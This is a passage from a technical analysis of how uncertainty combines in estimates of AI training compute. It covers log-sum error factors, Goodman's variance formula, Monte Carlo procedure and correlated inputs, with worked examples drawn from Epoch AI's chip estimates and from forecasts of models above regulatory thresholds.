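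| Factor | Median | Error factor k | 90% interval | (ln k)² | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in operation | 16 million H100e | 1.3 | 12.3 to 20.8 million | 0.069 | 7% |
| Developer share | 10% | 1.6 | 6.3% to 16% | 0.221 | 22% |
| Run share | 20% | 2 | 10% to 40% | 0.480 | 48% |
| Utilization | 30% | 1.3 | 23% to 39% | 0.069 | 7% |
| Duration | 120 days | 1.5 | 80 to 180 days | 0.164 | 16% |
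| Training compute | 1.0e27 FLOP | 2.72 | 3.7e26 to 2.7e27 FLOP | 1.003 | 100% |

The combined error factor is about 2.7, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.61. The run share alone would give an error factor of 2, and the other four factors together would give 2.06.

Because the rule adds the squares of the log standard deviations, larger errors contribute disproportionately to the total. The log standard deviation of the run share is 2.6 times that of chips in operation, so the run share contributes seven times as much to the total log variance.

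### Multiplying the ends of the intervals

One shortcut is to multiply all the low ends together for a low estimate and all the high ends for a high one. In the example, this gives a range of 1.2e26 to 8.1e27 FLOP, with an error factor of 8.1, the product of the five separate error factors.

This range is far too wide for a 90% interval. If the factors are independent, its ends lie 3.44 log standard deviations from the median, and a lognormal quantity falls within that distance 99.94% of the time. The range would therefore miss the true value about once in 1,700 estimates, instead of once in ten. The shortcut gives a true 90% interval only if all five errors are perfectly correlated.

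The mistake matters most when someone uses the interval to judge whether a run passed a threshold. With an error factor of 2.72, the chance that this run used more than 5e27 FLOP is about 0.4%. A reader who mistook the shortcut's range for a 90% interval would put that chance at 10%.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the same problem in risk assessment, where it is also called "creeping safety". Cautious assessors use a high estimate for every input, which makes the result more extreme than any of the inputs. How much more extreme depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the chosen percentile. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of two equally uncertain lognormal factors gives the 99th percentile of their product, and doing the same with five factors gives the 99.99th.

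### Where better evidence would help most

The same arithmetic shows which factor is most worth researching. Halving a factor's uncertainty means halving its log standard deviation, or equivalently, taking the square root of its error factor. For the run share, this would narrow the interval from 10%–40% to 14%–28%.

| Factor improved | Error factor before | Error factor after | Combined error factor |
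|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.72 |
| Chips in operation | 1.3 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Developer share | 1.6 | 1.26 | 2.50 |
| Run share | 2 | 1.41 | 2.23 |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Duration | 1.5 | 1.22 | 2.56 |

Halving the uncertainty of the run share would reduce the combined error factor almost as much as halving the uncertainty of all the other factors at once, which would bring it to 2.19. Even a perfect count of the world's operating chips would only reduce it to 2.63. Public evidence is best on chip sales, but improving that evidence further would help least.

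Once an analyst has halved the uncertainty of the run share, the developer share becomes the largest source of error and so the next priority. Halving its uncertainty too would bring the combined error factor down to 2.0.

A disclosure that replaces several factors at once reduces the uncertainty more than any of these improvements. If a developer publishes the exact number of chips in a run, only utilization and duration remain uncertain, and the error factor falls from 2.72 to 1.62. If the developer publishes chip-hours instead, only utilization remains uncertain, and the error factor falls to 1.3. For GPT-6 Astra, whose training dates are unknown, error factors of 2 for duration and 1.3 for utilization would combine to 2.1 even if the public chip count were exact.

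### Why products tend towards a lognormal shape

If the factors are independent and each is exactly lognormal, their product is lognormal too, because its logarithm is a sum of independent normal quantities, which is also normal. Real factors aren't exactly lognormal. A share, for example, can't exceed 100%, but a lognormal quantity has no upper limit.

The product can still be close to lognormal because of what *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, calls the multiplicative central limit theorem. The ordinary central limit theorem holds that, under fairly broad conditions, a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal even if the quantities are not. Extreme totals are less likely than middling ones because they require most of the quantities to be extreme in the same direction, whereas many combinations of high and low quantities give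 a middling total. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so the theorem also implies that a product of many independent factors is approximately lognormal. The notes give the example of a pollutant that passes through successive dilutions, each of which multiplies its concentration by some fraction. *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) likewise explains that independent effects lead to normal distributions when they add and lognormal ones when they multiply.

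The theorem concerns large numbers of factors, none of which dominates. The chain has about five, and the run share accounts for almost half of the squared error. *Excess kurtosis* measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. If the logarithms of five factors have the same non-normal shape and are equally uncertain, the logarithm of their product has 20% of the excess kurtosis of a single factor's logarithm. With the unequal uncertainties in the example, it has 31%, about as much as with three equally uncertain factors. If the log standard deviation of the run share were twice as large, it would have 63%, and the shape of the result would depend mostly on the shape of the run share.

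An analyst who uses the formula should therefore check the shape of the most uncertain factor's distribution most carefully. If a developer gave a run either 10% or 40% of its chips, the product's distribution would have two peaks, and the formula's median would fall in the dip between them.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

Multiplying the medians of independent lognormal factors gives the median of the product, 1.0e27 FLOP in the example. The mean is higher because the distribution isn't symmetrical. At the top of the 90% interval, the run is 1.7e27 FLOP larger than the median, but at the bottom it is only 0.6e27 smaller. The large values therefore pull the average up. For a lognormal quantity with log standard deviation s,

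mean = median × e^(s²/2)

Here s² is 0.371, so the mean is 1.2e27 FLOP, or 1.20 times the median. The true value has a 38% chance of being above the mean.

The median is the more natural central estimate for a single run, but the mean is the right choice for totals. The mean of a total is the sum of the individual means, which is generally not true of medians. If ten runs each had a median of 1.0e27 FLOP and the same uncertainty, their expected total would be 1.2e28 FLOP, not the 1.0e28 FLOP found by adding the medians.

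Means of independent factors can also be multiplied. In the example, multiplying all five means gives the mean of the product, and multiplying all five medians gives its median. The run share has a median of 20% but a mean of 21.9%, so an analyst who takes a mean from one source and a median from another gets a result between the product's median and its mean.

Published central values often aren't labelled as means or medians. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives the example of a component with a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours and an error factor of 9. If 50 is the median, the mean is 122 and the 95th percentile is 450. If 50 is the mean, the median is only 20 and the 95th percentile is 184. An analyst who widens the uncertainty while holding the mean fixed therefore lowers the median, perhaps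 unintentionally.

Britton and colleagues recommend treating a reported value as the median by default. That also seems sensible for inputs such as Dean's 40% run share, which the forecast gives as a single number. At an error factor of 2, treating the 40% as the mean instead would change the run share by 9%, much less than the uncertainty.

### Goodman's exact formula

Statisticians also have a formula for the variance of a product that doesn't require lognormal factors or logarithms. Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, extended his own 1960 result for two factors to any number of them. The formula uses each factor's *coefficient of variation* c, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For independent factors,

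variance of the product = (product of the means)² × [(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)(1 + c₃²)… − 1]

The expression in square brackets is the squared coefficient of variation of the product. For two factors, it equals c₁² + c₂² + c₁²c₂². A common approximation leaves out the last term. Goodman showed in 1960 that for independent factors the approximate variance is always smaller than the exact one. The missing term is negligible when both factors are known to within a few percent, but it grows quickly as the uncertainty increases.

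In the five-factor example, the coefficients of variation are 16% for chips in operation, 29% for the developer share, 44% for the run share, 16% for utilization and 25% for duration. Goodman's formula gives 67% for the product, while adding the squares and taking the square root gives 63%.

For lognormal factors, Goodman's formula and the log-sum rule agree exactly. Each bracket in Goodman's formula, 1 + c², equals e^(s²), so multiplying the brackets is the same as adding the squared log standard deviations. Goodman notes that his general formula had already appeared in a 1952 article by Shellard, who used it to study approximately lognormal products.

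Goodman's formula applies more widely because the factors' distributions can have any shape, as long as their means and variances exist and the means aren't zero. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) showed that two factors don't have to be fully independent either, as long as the mean and variance of one stay the same whatever the value of the other.

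Goodman's formula gives only a variance, so an analyst who wants a 90% interval still has to assume a shape for the distribution. If it's normal, the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, or −1.2e26 to 2.5e27 FLOP, but a training run can't use a negative number of operations. The lognormal interval, 3.7e26 to 2.7e27 FLOP, is entirely positive, so the log-sum rule is usually more useful for the chain. Goodman's formula is better suited to checking a simulation, whose variance should match the formula's when the inputs are independent.

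### Checking the rule against Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI publishes intervals for both the inputs and the results of its simulations, so the log-sum rule can be tested. Its median estimate is that Google had 3.42 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million, or an error factor of 1.32. The median estimate for DeepMind's share is 46%, with an interval of 32% to 67%, or an error factor of 1.45. The rule combines these two error factors into 1.59. Multiplying the medians gives 1.57 million H100e, so the calculated interval is 0.99 to 2.49 million.

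Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.58 million and an interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million. Its error factor is also 1.59. Multiplying the ends of the input intervals would have given an interval of 0.84 to 3.05 million, with an error factor of 1.91.

The same comparison works for DeepMind a year earlier and for Meta's AI division in both years:

| Laboratory and date | Error factor, chips in operation | Error factor, laboratory's share | Combined by the rule | Published by Epoch AI |
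|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Google DeepMind, end of 2024 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| Meta, end of 2025, owned chips only | 1.32 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Meta, end of 2024 | 1.45 | 1.80 | 2.01 | 1.97 |

The rule comes within about 2% of the simulation in every case. Its interval is slightly too wide for 2024, when the intervals for chips in operation were more lopsided than in 2025. The 2025 row for Meta leaves out rented cloud capacity, because Epoch AI adds those chips to the total and the rule covers only multiplication.

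The formula and the simulation should agree, because Epoch AI mostly uses lognormal inputs and specifies no correlation between the number of chips a company has running and the fraction its laboratory uses. Their agreement shows that a calculator can replace the simulation for this step, but it provides no evidence that DeepMind's true number of chips lies between 1.01 and 2.55 million.

The rule can also extend the estimate from DeepMind's chips to a training run. The error factors are 1.59 for the chips, 2.2 for the run share, 1.55 for utilization and 1.48 for duration. If the errors are independent, the combined error factor is 3.0, and the run share accounts for more than half of the squared error. If Google published the exact number of chips DeepMind uses, the combined error factor would fall only to 2.7.

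## When is simulation better than the formula?

For independent lognormal factors, the log-sum rule is exact and a simulation only approximates it. Simulation is better when an important factor isn't lognormal, or when the quantity being estimated isn't a product. For example, the size of the world's largest training run is the maximum of several products, and the number of models above a regulatory threshold is a count.

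### The procedure

The standard reference for Monte Carlo simulation of this kind is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as JCGM 101. A joint committee of eight international bodies, including the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), wrote it for measurement laboratories, but it covers any calculation that turns several uncertain inputs into one result. Applied to the chain, the procedure has six steps:

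1. Choose a probability distribution for each factor.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible size for the training run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and sort the results from smallest to largest.
5. Read off the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. With 100,000 results, the percentiles are the 5,000th and the 95,000th in the sorted list.
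6. Run more draws and check that these numbers barely change.

In the five-factor example with a median of 1.0e27 FLOP, one draw might give 15.0 million chips in operation, a developer share of 12.6%, a run share of 31.8%, a utilization of 29.1% and a duration of 94 days. Their product is 1.4e27 FLOP. The next draw might give a product of 6e26 FLOP. The sorted products from all the draws approximate the whole distribution.

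The number of draws needed depends on how far out the percentiles lie, because few draws fall in the tails. OIML recommends at least 10,000 divided by the probability outside the interval, which is 100,000 draws for a 90% interval. In the five-factor example, the ends of the interval would typically be off by about 4% with 1,000 draws and 0.4% with 100,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so each extra digit of precision takes a hundred times as many draws. For a simple model, the number of draws hardly matters, since a personal computer can do a million in a few seconds.

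The guide also gives a stopping rule for step 6. The analyst runs batches of 10,000 draws, calculates the mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the interval for each batch, and averages each of these four numbers over all the batches so far. The analyst stops when twice the standard error of every average is smaller than the guide's tolerance of half a unit in the last meaningful digit of the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is about 8e26 FLOP, so with one meaningful digit the tolerance is 0.5e26 FLOP.

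This check only catches errors from random sampling, not errors in the input ranges.

A simulated interval can also differ from a published one because the two are defined differently. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile leaves out 5% of the results on each side, but the guide also allows the shortest range that contains 90% of the results. These ranges differ when the distribution is skewed. In the five-factor example, the percentile range is 3.7e26 to 2.7e27 FLOP, and the shortest range is about 2.1e26 to 2.2e27 FLOP.

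### Testing the formula against a simulation

The guide compares simulation with an older method that adds squared standard deviations and assumes the result is normal. The log-sum rule applies that method to logarithms. The guide warns that the older method's interval may be wrong when the input that contributes most to the error isn't normal. In the chain, that input is the run share, so the log-sum rule's interval may be wrong if the run share isn't lognormal.

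When in doubt, the guide recommends doing both calculations and comparing the ends of the two intervals. If they agree to within the tolerance, the formula is good enough for that problem and later ones like it. The log-sum rule narrowly fails this test for Google DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025. The standard deviation is about 0.5 million H100e, so the tolerance is 0.05 million. The rule's lower end differs from the simulation's by 0.02 million, but its upper end, 2.49 million, is 0.06 million too low. A gap of 2% is harmless in an estimate whose inputs are largely guesses, and an analyst could reasonably set a looser tolerance than a measurement laboratory would.

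The disagreement is sometimes larger. The table compares four results from Epoch AI's simulations with lognormal estimates that need only a calculator. Each entry gives the median and the 90% interval.

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's simulation | Lognormal calculation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, megawatts | 1,950 (1,441 to 2,291) | 1,950 (1,554 to 2,447) |
| SpaceXAI's chips, thousand H100e | 635 (587 to 787) | 635 (548 to 735) |
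| Chips Google owns, million H100e | 4.98 (4.25 to 5.85) | 4.98 (4.24 to 5.85) |
| Chips Meta's laboratory uses, thousand H100e | 996 (606 to 1,640) | 993 (603 to 1,630) |

### A figure with two possible meanings

OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts could refer to the power its computing equipment draws, or to the power of whole data centers, including cooling. Epoch AI assigns a probability of 90% to the first reading and 10% to the second. The simulation therefore leaves the figure almost unchanged in about 90% of draws and divides it by a number between 1.1 and 1.7 in the rest.

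The resulting distribution has a longer tail below the median than above it, because OpenAI has far less computing power than the median estimate if the figure refers to whole data centers, and it could not have more than the median by as large a margin. The log-sum rule gives an interval of nearly the right width, with an error factor of 1.26, but places it evenly around the median, so both ends are about 7% too high.

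For this adjustment alone, the 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 1.05 times the disclosed figure. The lower end depends heavily on the probability given to the less likely reading, the whole-data-center case. Epoch AI gave that case a 10% probability, so the lowest 5% of all draws are the lower half of the case, and 0.73 is its median. If the probability were 4%, all of its draws would fall below the 5th percentile and the lower end would rise to about 0.93. Few people can tell a 4% chance from a 10% chance on this kind of evidence. When two readings of a source lead to clearly different answers, publishing a separate estimate for each is more informative than publishing only the blended interval.

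The skew almost disappears in an estimate of OpenAI's largest training run, because the number of chips accounts for only about 7% of the squared error, given the error factors estimated earlier for run share, utilization and duration. The lognormal formula is therefore adequate for the run, even though it is slightly wrong for the number of chips.

### A number with a floor

SpaceXAI's estimate is skewed the other way. Epoch AI treats 554,000 H100e at the two Memphis data centers as certain. It gives a one-in-three chance that some of the next group of chips, which totals 278,000 H100e when complete, was also running by the end of 2025. It adds 30,000 to 122,000 H100e for other sites and rented capacity.

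A lognormal distribution with the same median and average error factor has its 5th percentile at 548,000 H100e, so it gives a more than 5% chance that the fleet is smaller than the number of chips Epoch AI has already counted. It also puts the upper end about 50,000 H100e too low, because it can't represent a large group of chips that may or may not have been switched on. It is better to keep the known chips fixed and use a probability distribution only for the rest.

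### Shares that exceed 100%

A lognormal run share with a 90% interval of 10% to 50% has about a 1 in 900 chance of exceeding 100%, which an analyst can ignore. The chance rises quickly for larger shares. A small developer might devote most of its chips to one run, and a share with a median of 60% and an error factor of 1.8 would exceed 100% in almost 8% of draws.

The simplest fix is to clip the values. Epoch AI's model for Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) draws the lab's share of the company's operating chips from a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 33% to 80%. It replaces any value above 90% with 90%, which happens in about 2% of draws, and any value below 10% with 10%. This prevents shares above 100%, but it also makes a share of exactly 90% more likely than one of 89%, which is a result of the clipping and not of any evidence about Meta.

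A distribution limited to the range from 0 to 100% avoids this. Two options are the beta distribution and a normal distribution applied to the logarithm of the odds (the share divided by what is left over). A share of 80% has odds of 4, and even enormous odds correspond to a share just below 100%.

The choice of distribution affects the middle more than the extremes. With a 90% interval of 33% to 80%, the lognormal has a median of 51% and the odds-based distribution has a median of 58%. Switching to the odds-based distribution would raise the median estimate of MSL's own chips by about 14% without changing the stated interval. If an analyst publishes only the ends of an interval, others may assume a different distribution and get a different median.

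The shape of the distribution hardly matters when the range is narrow. Epoch AI's price range for the H100 in 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, has a median of about $28,300 if the price is lognormal and $28,500 if it is normal. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the medians and intervals changed only slightly in January 2026, when Epoch AI switched to lognormal distributions for the prices of AMD's chips, which had been uniform (equally likely anywhere in a range), and of Google's TPUs, which had been normal. The shape matters more for the run share because its range is much wider. A range of 10% to 50% has a median of 22% if lognormal and 30% if normal.

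### Chains that contain sums

Some estimates also add quantities, which the log-sum rule doesn't cover because the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms. For example, Google's fleet is the sum of its Nvidia chips and its TPUs, and MSL uses part of Meta's own fleet plus whatever Meta rents.

An analyst can still estimate the total by hand. The means of the parts add up, and if the parts are independent, so do their variances in ordinary units. The analyst then fits a lognormal distribution with that total mean and variance, a shortcut that radio engineers call the Fenton–Wilkinson method. For Google, the mean is 5.00 million H100e and the standard deviation is 0.49 million, which gives an interval of 4.24 to 5.85 million, almost identical to Epoch AI's.

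The shortcut also comes within 1% of the simulation for Meta, even though Meta's active rented capacity may have been zero. Zero has no logarithm, but it can be included in a mean and a variance, which are what the shortcut uses. The rented chips are also few compared with Meta's own, so their unusual distribution has little effect on the total.

Sums are therefore a weaker reason to simulate than they first appear. Simulation is still more practical, because the hand calculation for Meta takes a dozen steps, each of which could go wrong, while a simulation needs only one more line of code.

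### The largest run in the world

Forecasts and regulations often concern the largest training run across all developers. An estimate based only on the developer with the most chips is too low, because another developer may turn out to have the largest run.

Suppose the estimates for three developers' runs have the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and their errors are independent. The largest run is below a given size only if all three runs are. The median of the largest run is therefore the size that each run has a 79.4% chance of being below, since 0.794³ is 0.5. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.82 standard deviations above the median, so the median of the largest run is e^(0.82 × 0.5), or about 1.5, times the median for any one developer.

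If the three errors are identical, for example because the analyst overestimated everyone's run share by the same factor, the three runs are always the same size. The largest then has the same median as each run, so the multiplier is 1.0. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.3.

Independence also makes the interval narrower in relative terms, because all three developers are unlikely to have small runs at once. The 90% interval for one developer runs from 0.44 to 2.3 times the median, while for the largest of three independent runs it is 0.85 to 2.9 times.

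Simulation is easier than the formula when developers aren't equal, as is the case in practice. In each draw, the analyst calculates a run for every developer and keeps the largest. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.58 million for DeepMind, but both are uncertain enough that DeepMind has roughly a 40% chance of having more, if the errors are independent. Taking the largest fleet in each draw among the five developers that Epoch AI covers gives a median of about 1.9 million H100e, 8% more than OpenAI's median.

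The difference is greater for training runs because the uncertainties are larger. Suppose each of the five developers has one main run, with a median run share of 22%, a utilization of 28%, a duration of 122 days and the error factors estimated earlier. OpenAI's run then has a median of 1.1e27 FLOP. The largest of the five runs has a median of about 1.8e27 FLOP if all the errors are independent, but only about 1.2e27 if the errors in run share, utilization and duration are the same for all five. The assumption about correlation therefore changes the median as well as the width of the interval, whereas in a simple product of lognormal factors it changes only the width.

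### Counting the models above a threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used simulation to forecast how many models will exceed training compute thresholds, mainly the 1e25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and the 1e26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the government dropped in May 2025.

Kumar and Manning work down from the total, unlike a chain for a single developer. They project the growth of AI compute and assume that 40% or 30% of it goes to training. They then draw the largest model's share of training compute from a range of 5% to 50%. This gives the size of the largest run without modeling individual developers and finding the maximum. To count how many models pass the threshold, they must also divide the remaining compute among smaller models. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and also tested their method against past data.

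| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The range for the largest model's share is very wide, with a log standard deviation of about 0.6 if the draws are spread evenly over the range and 0.7 if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Both are larger than the 0.49 estimated earlier for one developer's run share. A thousand repetitions are too few for a 90% interval by the measurement guide's standard, but the sampling error is only about 2% at each end, or a handful of models, so the assumptions matter far more than the number of repetitions.

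The error factors of the two forecasts, 1.7 and 1.8, seem modest for a projection several years ahead, but the number of models above a threshold changes little when compute estimates are wrong. Raising the threshold tenfold only halves the median count, from 165 to 81, so if every model used twice as much compute as expected, the number above 1e26 FLOP would rise from 81 to only about 100. A forecast of the number of models can therefore be fairly narrow even if their sizes are very uncertain.

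In a separate projection, Epoch AI extrapolated current trends to about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give roughly 105 at the end of 2028. That is somewhat above Kumar and Manning's median, even though Epoch AI counts only notable models that involved a new training run, but it is well inside their interval.

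A simulation of several years must also specify whether errors in the growth rate persist from year to year. Suppose annual growth has an error factor of 1.2. If the simulation draws one growth rate and applies it to all four years from 2025 to 2028, the error compounds to a factor of 1.2⁴, or 2.1. If it draws a new rate each year, high and low years partly cancel, and the error factor is 1.44. A single draw suits uncertainty about the long-run trend, while yearly draws suit temporary disturbances such as a delayed chip. A forecast that includes only yearly draws is too narrow if the trend is uncertain.

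### Drawing inputs that depend on each other

Drawing correlated inputs separately produces combinations of values in the wrong proportions. OIML's guide says to draw them together from a joint distribution, which specifies how often each combination occurs.

An analyst can sometimes account for correlation between estimates without choosing a correlation value, by including their common cause in the simulation. The deployment lag is one such cause. In Epoch AI's models, a longer lag lowers the estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's estimate falls because fewer of the chips it added in 2025 would have been the efficient Blackwell type. An analyst comparing the three companies could draw one lag in each repetition and use it for all of them, so that their chip counts rise and fall together.

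When the common cause is hard to model, the usual method is to draw *correlated normal variables*. The analyst draws two independent values z₁ and z₂ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then mixes some of the first into the second:

x₁ = z₁

x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂

Here ρ is the desired correlation. The square root keeps the standard deviation of x₂ at 1. Each factor is then its median multiplied by e^(sx), where s is the standard deviation of the factor's logarithm.

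Epoch AI uses a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud chips and its share of the internal ones. Suppose one draw gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5. Then x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.07. The cloud share is 48%, well above its median of 35%, and the internal share is 57%, about equal to its median. Because of the correlation, the internal share is higher than the 51% that independent draws would have given. Epoch AI applies the same correlation to Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025, since the same news outlet reported both figures.

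With three or more factors, a standard procedure called Cholesky decomposition calculates how much of each independent draw to mix into the others. The chosen correlations must be compatible, and software normally rejects a set that isn't. For instance, if utilization had a correlation of 0.9 with both run share and duration, the correlation between run share and duration couldn't be below 0.62.

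A *copula* extends the method to distributions of any shape. It describes how the factors' percentiles are related without changing each factor's own distribution. With the most common type, the Gaussian copula, the analyst draws correlated normal variables as before, converts each to a percentile (a value of 1 is the 84th percentile), and looks up that percentile in the factor's distribution. If a run used either 10% or 40% of a developer's chips with equal probability, every percentile above the 50th would become 40%. For lognormal factors, the result is the same as multiplying by e^(sx).

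The type of copula affects how often extremes coincide. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, two factors both exceed their 95th percentiles in 1.2% of draws, compared with 0.25% if they are independent. A t copula makes joint extremes more common at the same correlation. Analysts could hardly determine from data which copula is right for the chain, because they know the true run share for only a few runs.

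The *Iman–Conover method*, which Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published in 1982, adds the correlation after the draws. The analyst draws each factor independently, puts its values in a column, and creates a matching column for each factor from correlated normal variables. The analyst then reorders each original column to match the ranking of its normal column. For example, if there are five draws and the normal values rank second, fifth, first, fourth and third, the analyst rearranges the five drawn durations to rank in that order too.

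Because the method only reorders each factor's simulated values, each factor keeps the same median and interval. This makes it convenient for adding a correlation to a finished simulation or combining results from different sources. The method controls the correlation between ranks, which differs slightly from the correlation between logarithms. For lognormal factors, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms corresponds to 0.48 between the ranks.

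Rearranging a column can also break correlations already in the model. If Google's and Meta's chip counts were calculated from the same drawn lags, shuffling only Google's column would pair a Google count based on a short lag with a Meta count based on a long one. The analyst should rearrange the original inputs, such as the lag, and recalculate everything that depends on them.

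## Do chip supply, concentration, utilization and duration move together?

A simulation can include any correlation, but the analyst has to supply it, and nobody has measured the correlation between most pairs of factors in the chain. The analyst can often work out at least the sign by asking why two errors would coincide. Two factors may share a real-world cause. For example, a shortage of memory chips reduces the supply of AI chips and also affects who gets them. Two estimates may share an input, such as the price of an H100, so that one wrong number distorts both. Or arithmetic may link the factors, because shares of a fixed total can't add up to more than 100%.

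Better data can remove a correlation that comes from a shared price estimate, but not one that comes from a memory shortage, which would affect several chip makers no matter how well analysts counted their chips.

### Trends and surprises

Many of the factors have been rising for years. Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year and their length by about 1.5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times faster each year from 2019 to 2025, while companies' share of all AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% to 80%.

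Any two quantities that rise steadily are almost perfectly correlated over time, whatever the reason. In Dean's forecast, the world's supply rises from 10 million H100e during Agent-0's training to 80 million during Agent-4's, and the leading company's share rises from 6% to 18%. Across the five runs, the correlation between the logarithms of supply and share is 0.99. But the forecast gives only a single number for each quantity in each run, so this correlation doesn't show whether errors in supply and share are related.

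An interval depends on whether *surprises* coincide. A surprise is the gap between the true value and the value the analyst expected, which already includes the trend. For example, if the world turns out to have 20% more chips than the analyst forecast, the interval depends on whether the leader's share is then more likely to be above or below its own forecast.

An analyst could subtract the trend from each series and correlate what remains, but each series has only seven yearly values from 2019 to 2025. With so few, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For most pairs of factors, the analyst therefore has to rely on mechanisms and individual cases.

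### Inputs that several estimates share

Shared inputs are the easiest source of correlation to find, because they appear in the published methods. Epoch AI uses the same price assumptions to estimate how many Nvidia chips each large buyer owns. If the assumed chip price is 10% too high, the count is about 9% too low for Google, Meta and every other buyer. Meta's estimated share of the world's Nvidia chips stays the same, because the error lowers Meta's count and the total by the same proportion.

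The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are also linked. The main figure for Anthropic's electrical power, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to investors. To convert that power into chips, Epoch AI reuses two assumptions from its OpenAI model: the mix of Nvidia chips and the allowance for equipment around the chips. The allowance has a median of 1.14 but could be as high as 1.35, which would lower OpenAI's chip count by about 16%. Anthropic's count would also fall, but by less, because about half of its power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

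The estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI also move together because they all depend on the deployment lag. For OpenAI, uncertainty about the lag multiplies the estimated computing power per megawatt by between 0.83 and 1.16. An analyst who draws these errors separately for each company will treat the estimates as more independent than they are.

Sometimes even the sign of the correlation is debatable. Epoch AI's model samples the quantities of Nvidia chips and TPUs that Google has independently, which Epoch AI calls a simplification. A mistake about Google's total purchases would push both estimates in the same direction. But if Google buys more TPUs because it's buying fewer Nvidia chips, the errors go in opposite directions.

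Forecasts share inputs too. Kumar and Manning take their training shares and most of their growth rate from Dean, so agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Their growth factor of about 4.1 a year is a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on Dean's 3.4 and the rest on a historical factor of 6.3. They describe the 3.4 as growth in all AI work, but in Dean's forecast it is growth in the leading company's compute, which includes that company's rising share. With Dean's growth factor for world supply, 2.25, the weighted average would be about 3.3.

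The same caution applies to some cross-checks. Epoch AI also estimates how much memory and manufacturing capacity AI chips use, but it takes the number of chips from its own sales data. The comparison is still useful because the estimates of total capacity come from other sources. In early 2025, the counted chips needed 99% of the estimated capacity for *advanced packaging*, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so a much higher chip count would have exceeded that capacity.

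### Chip supply and the leader's share

Demand from leading developers could make supply and concentration rise together. Dean expects chip production to grow because AI developers will earn tens of billions of dollars in revenue. If they earn more than expected, they can buy more chips, which gives chip makers a reason to expand. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company reportedly planned to double its quarterly spending on compute to about $6 billion.

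Chip makers can't expand immediately, though. While memory and packaging capacity are full, extra demand from one developer raises its share, and probably the price, without adding many chips to the total. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A surprise in demand should therefore mainly affect the developer share at first, and affect supply only after factories have expanded. The correlation is probably weaker in an estimate for next quarter than in a forecast for three years ahead.

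A shortage can also change which developers benefit from new supply. The world market for the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's part rose from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while everyone else's rose only from $9.6 billion to $10.7 billion. US export restrictions on China account for some of this. If Nvidia gains at the expense of other chip designers, OpenAI, which relies mostly on Nvidia, may gain relative to DeepMind and Anthropic, which use many chips from Google and Amazon.

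More supply could also reduce concentration. Kumar and Manning expect a growing number of developers to train models at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Their simulation therefore gives the largest model a typical share of about 16% of training compute in future years, compared with 27.5% in the version they tested on past data. More companies can reach any given size of run even while the top two increase their share, because a developer with a constant 2% share has three times as many chips when world supply triples.

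Dean forecast that world supply would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leader's share by 1.5 (1.4 in another part of the forecast). Epoch AI estimates that supply tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, so OpenAI's share grew by a factor of about 1.33. By these estimates, supply grew faster than Dean forecast and the leader's share more slowly. But Dean's rates are averages up to the end of 2027, and two years of one company's growth can't establish a correlation.

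The levels at the end of 2025 look like further evidence for a negative correlation. Dean's row for late 2025 lists 18 million H100e and a 9% share for the leader. The table compares that row with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e under three definitions of supply.

| Chips counted | World supply, H100e | Compared with Dean's 18 million | OpenAI's share | Compared with Dean's 9% |
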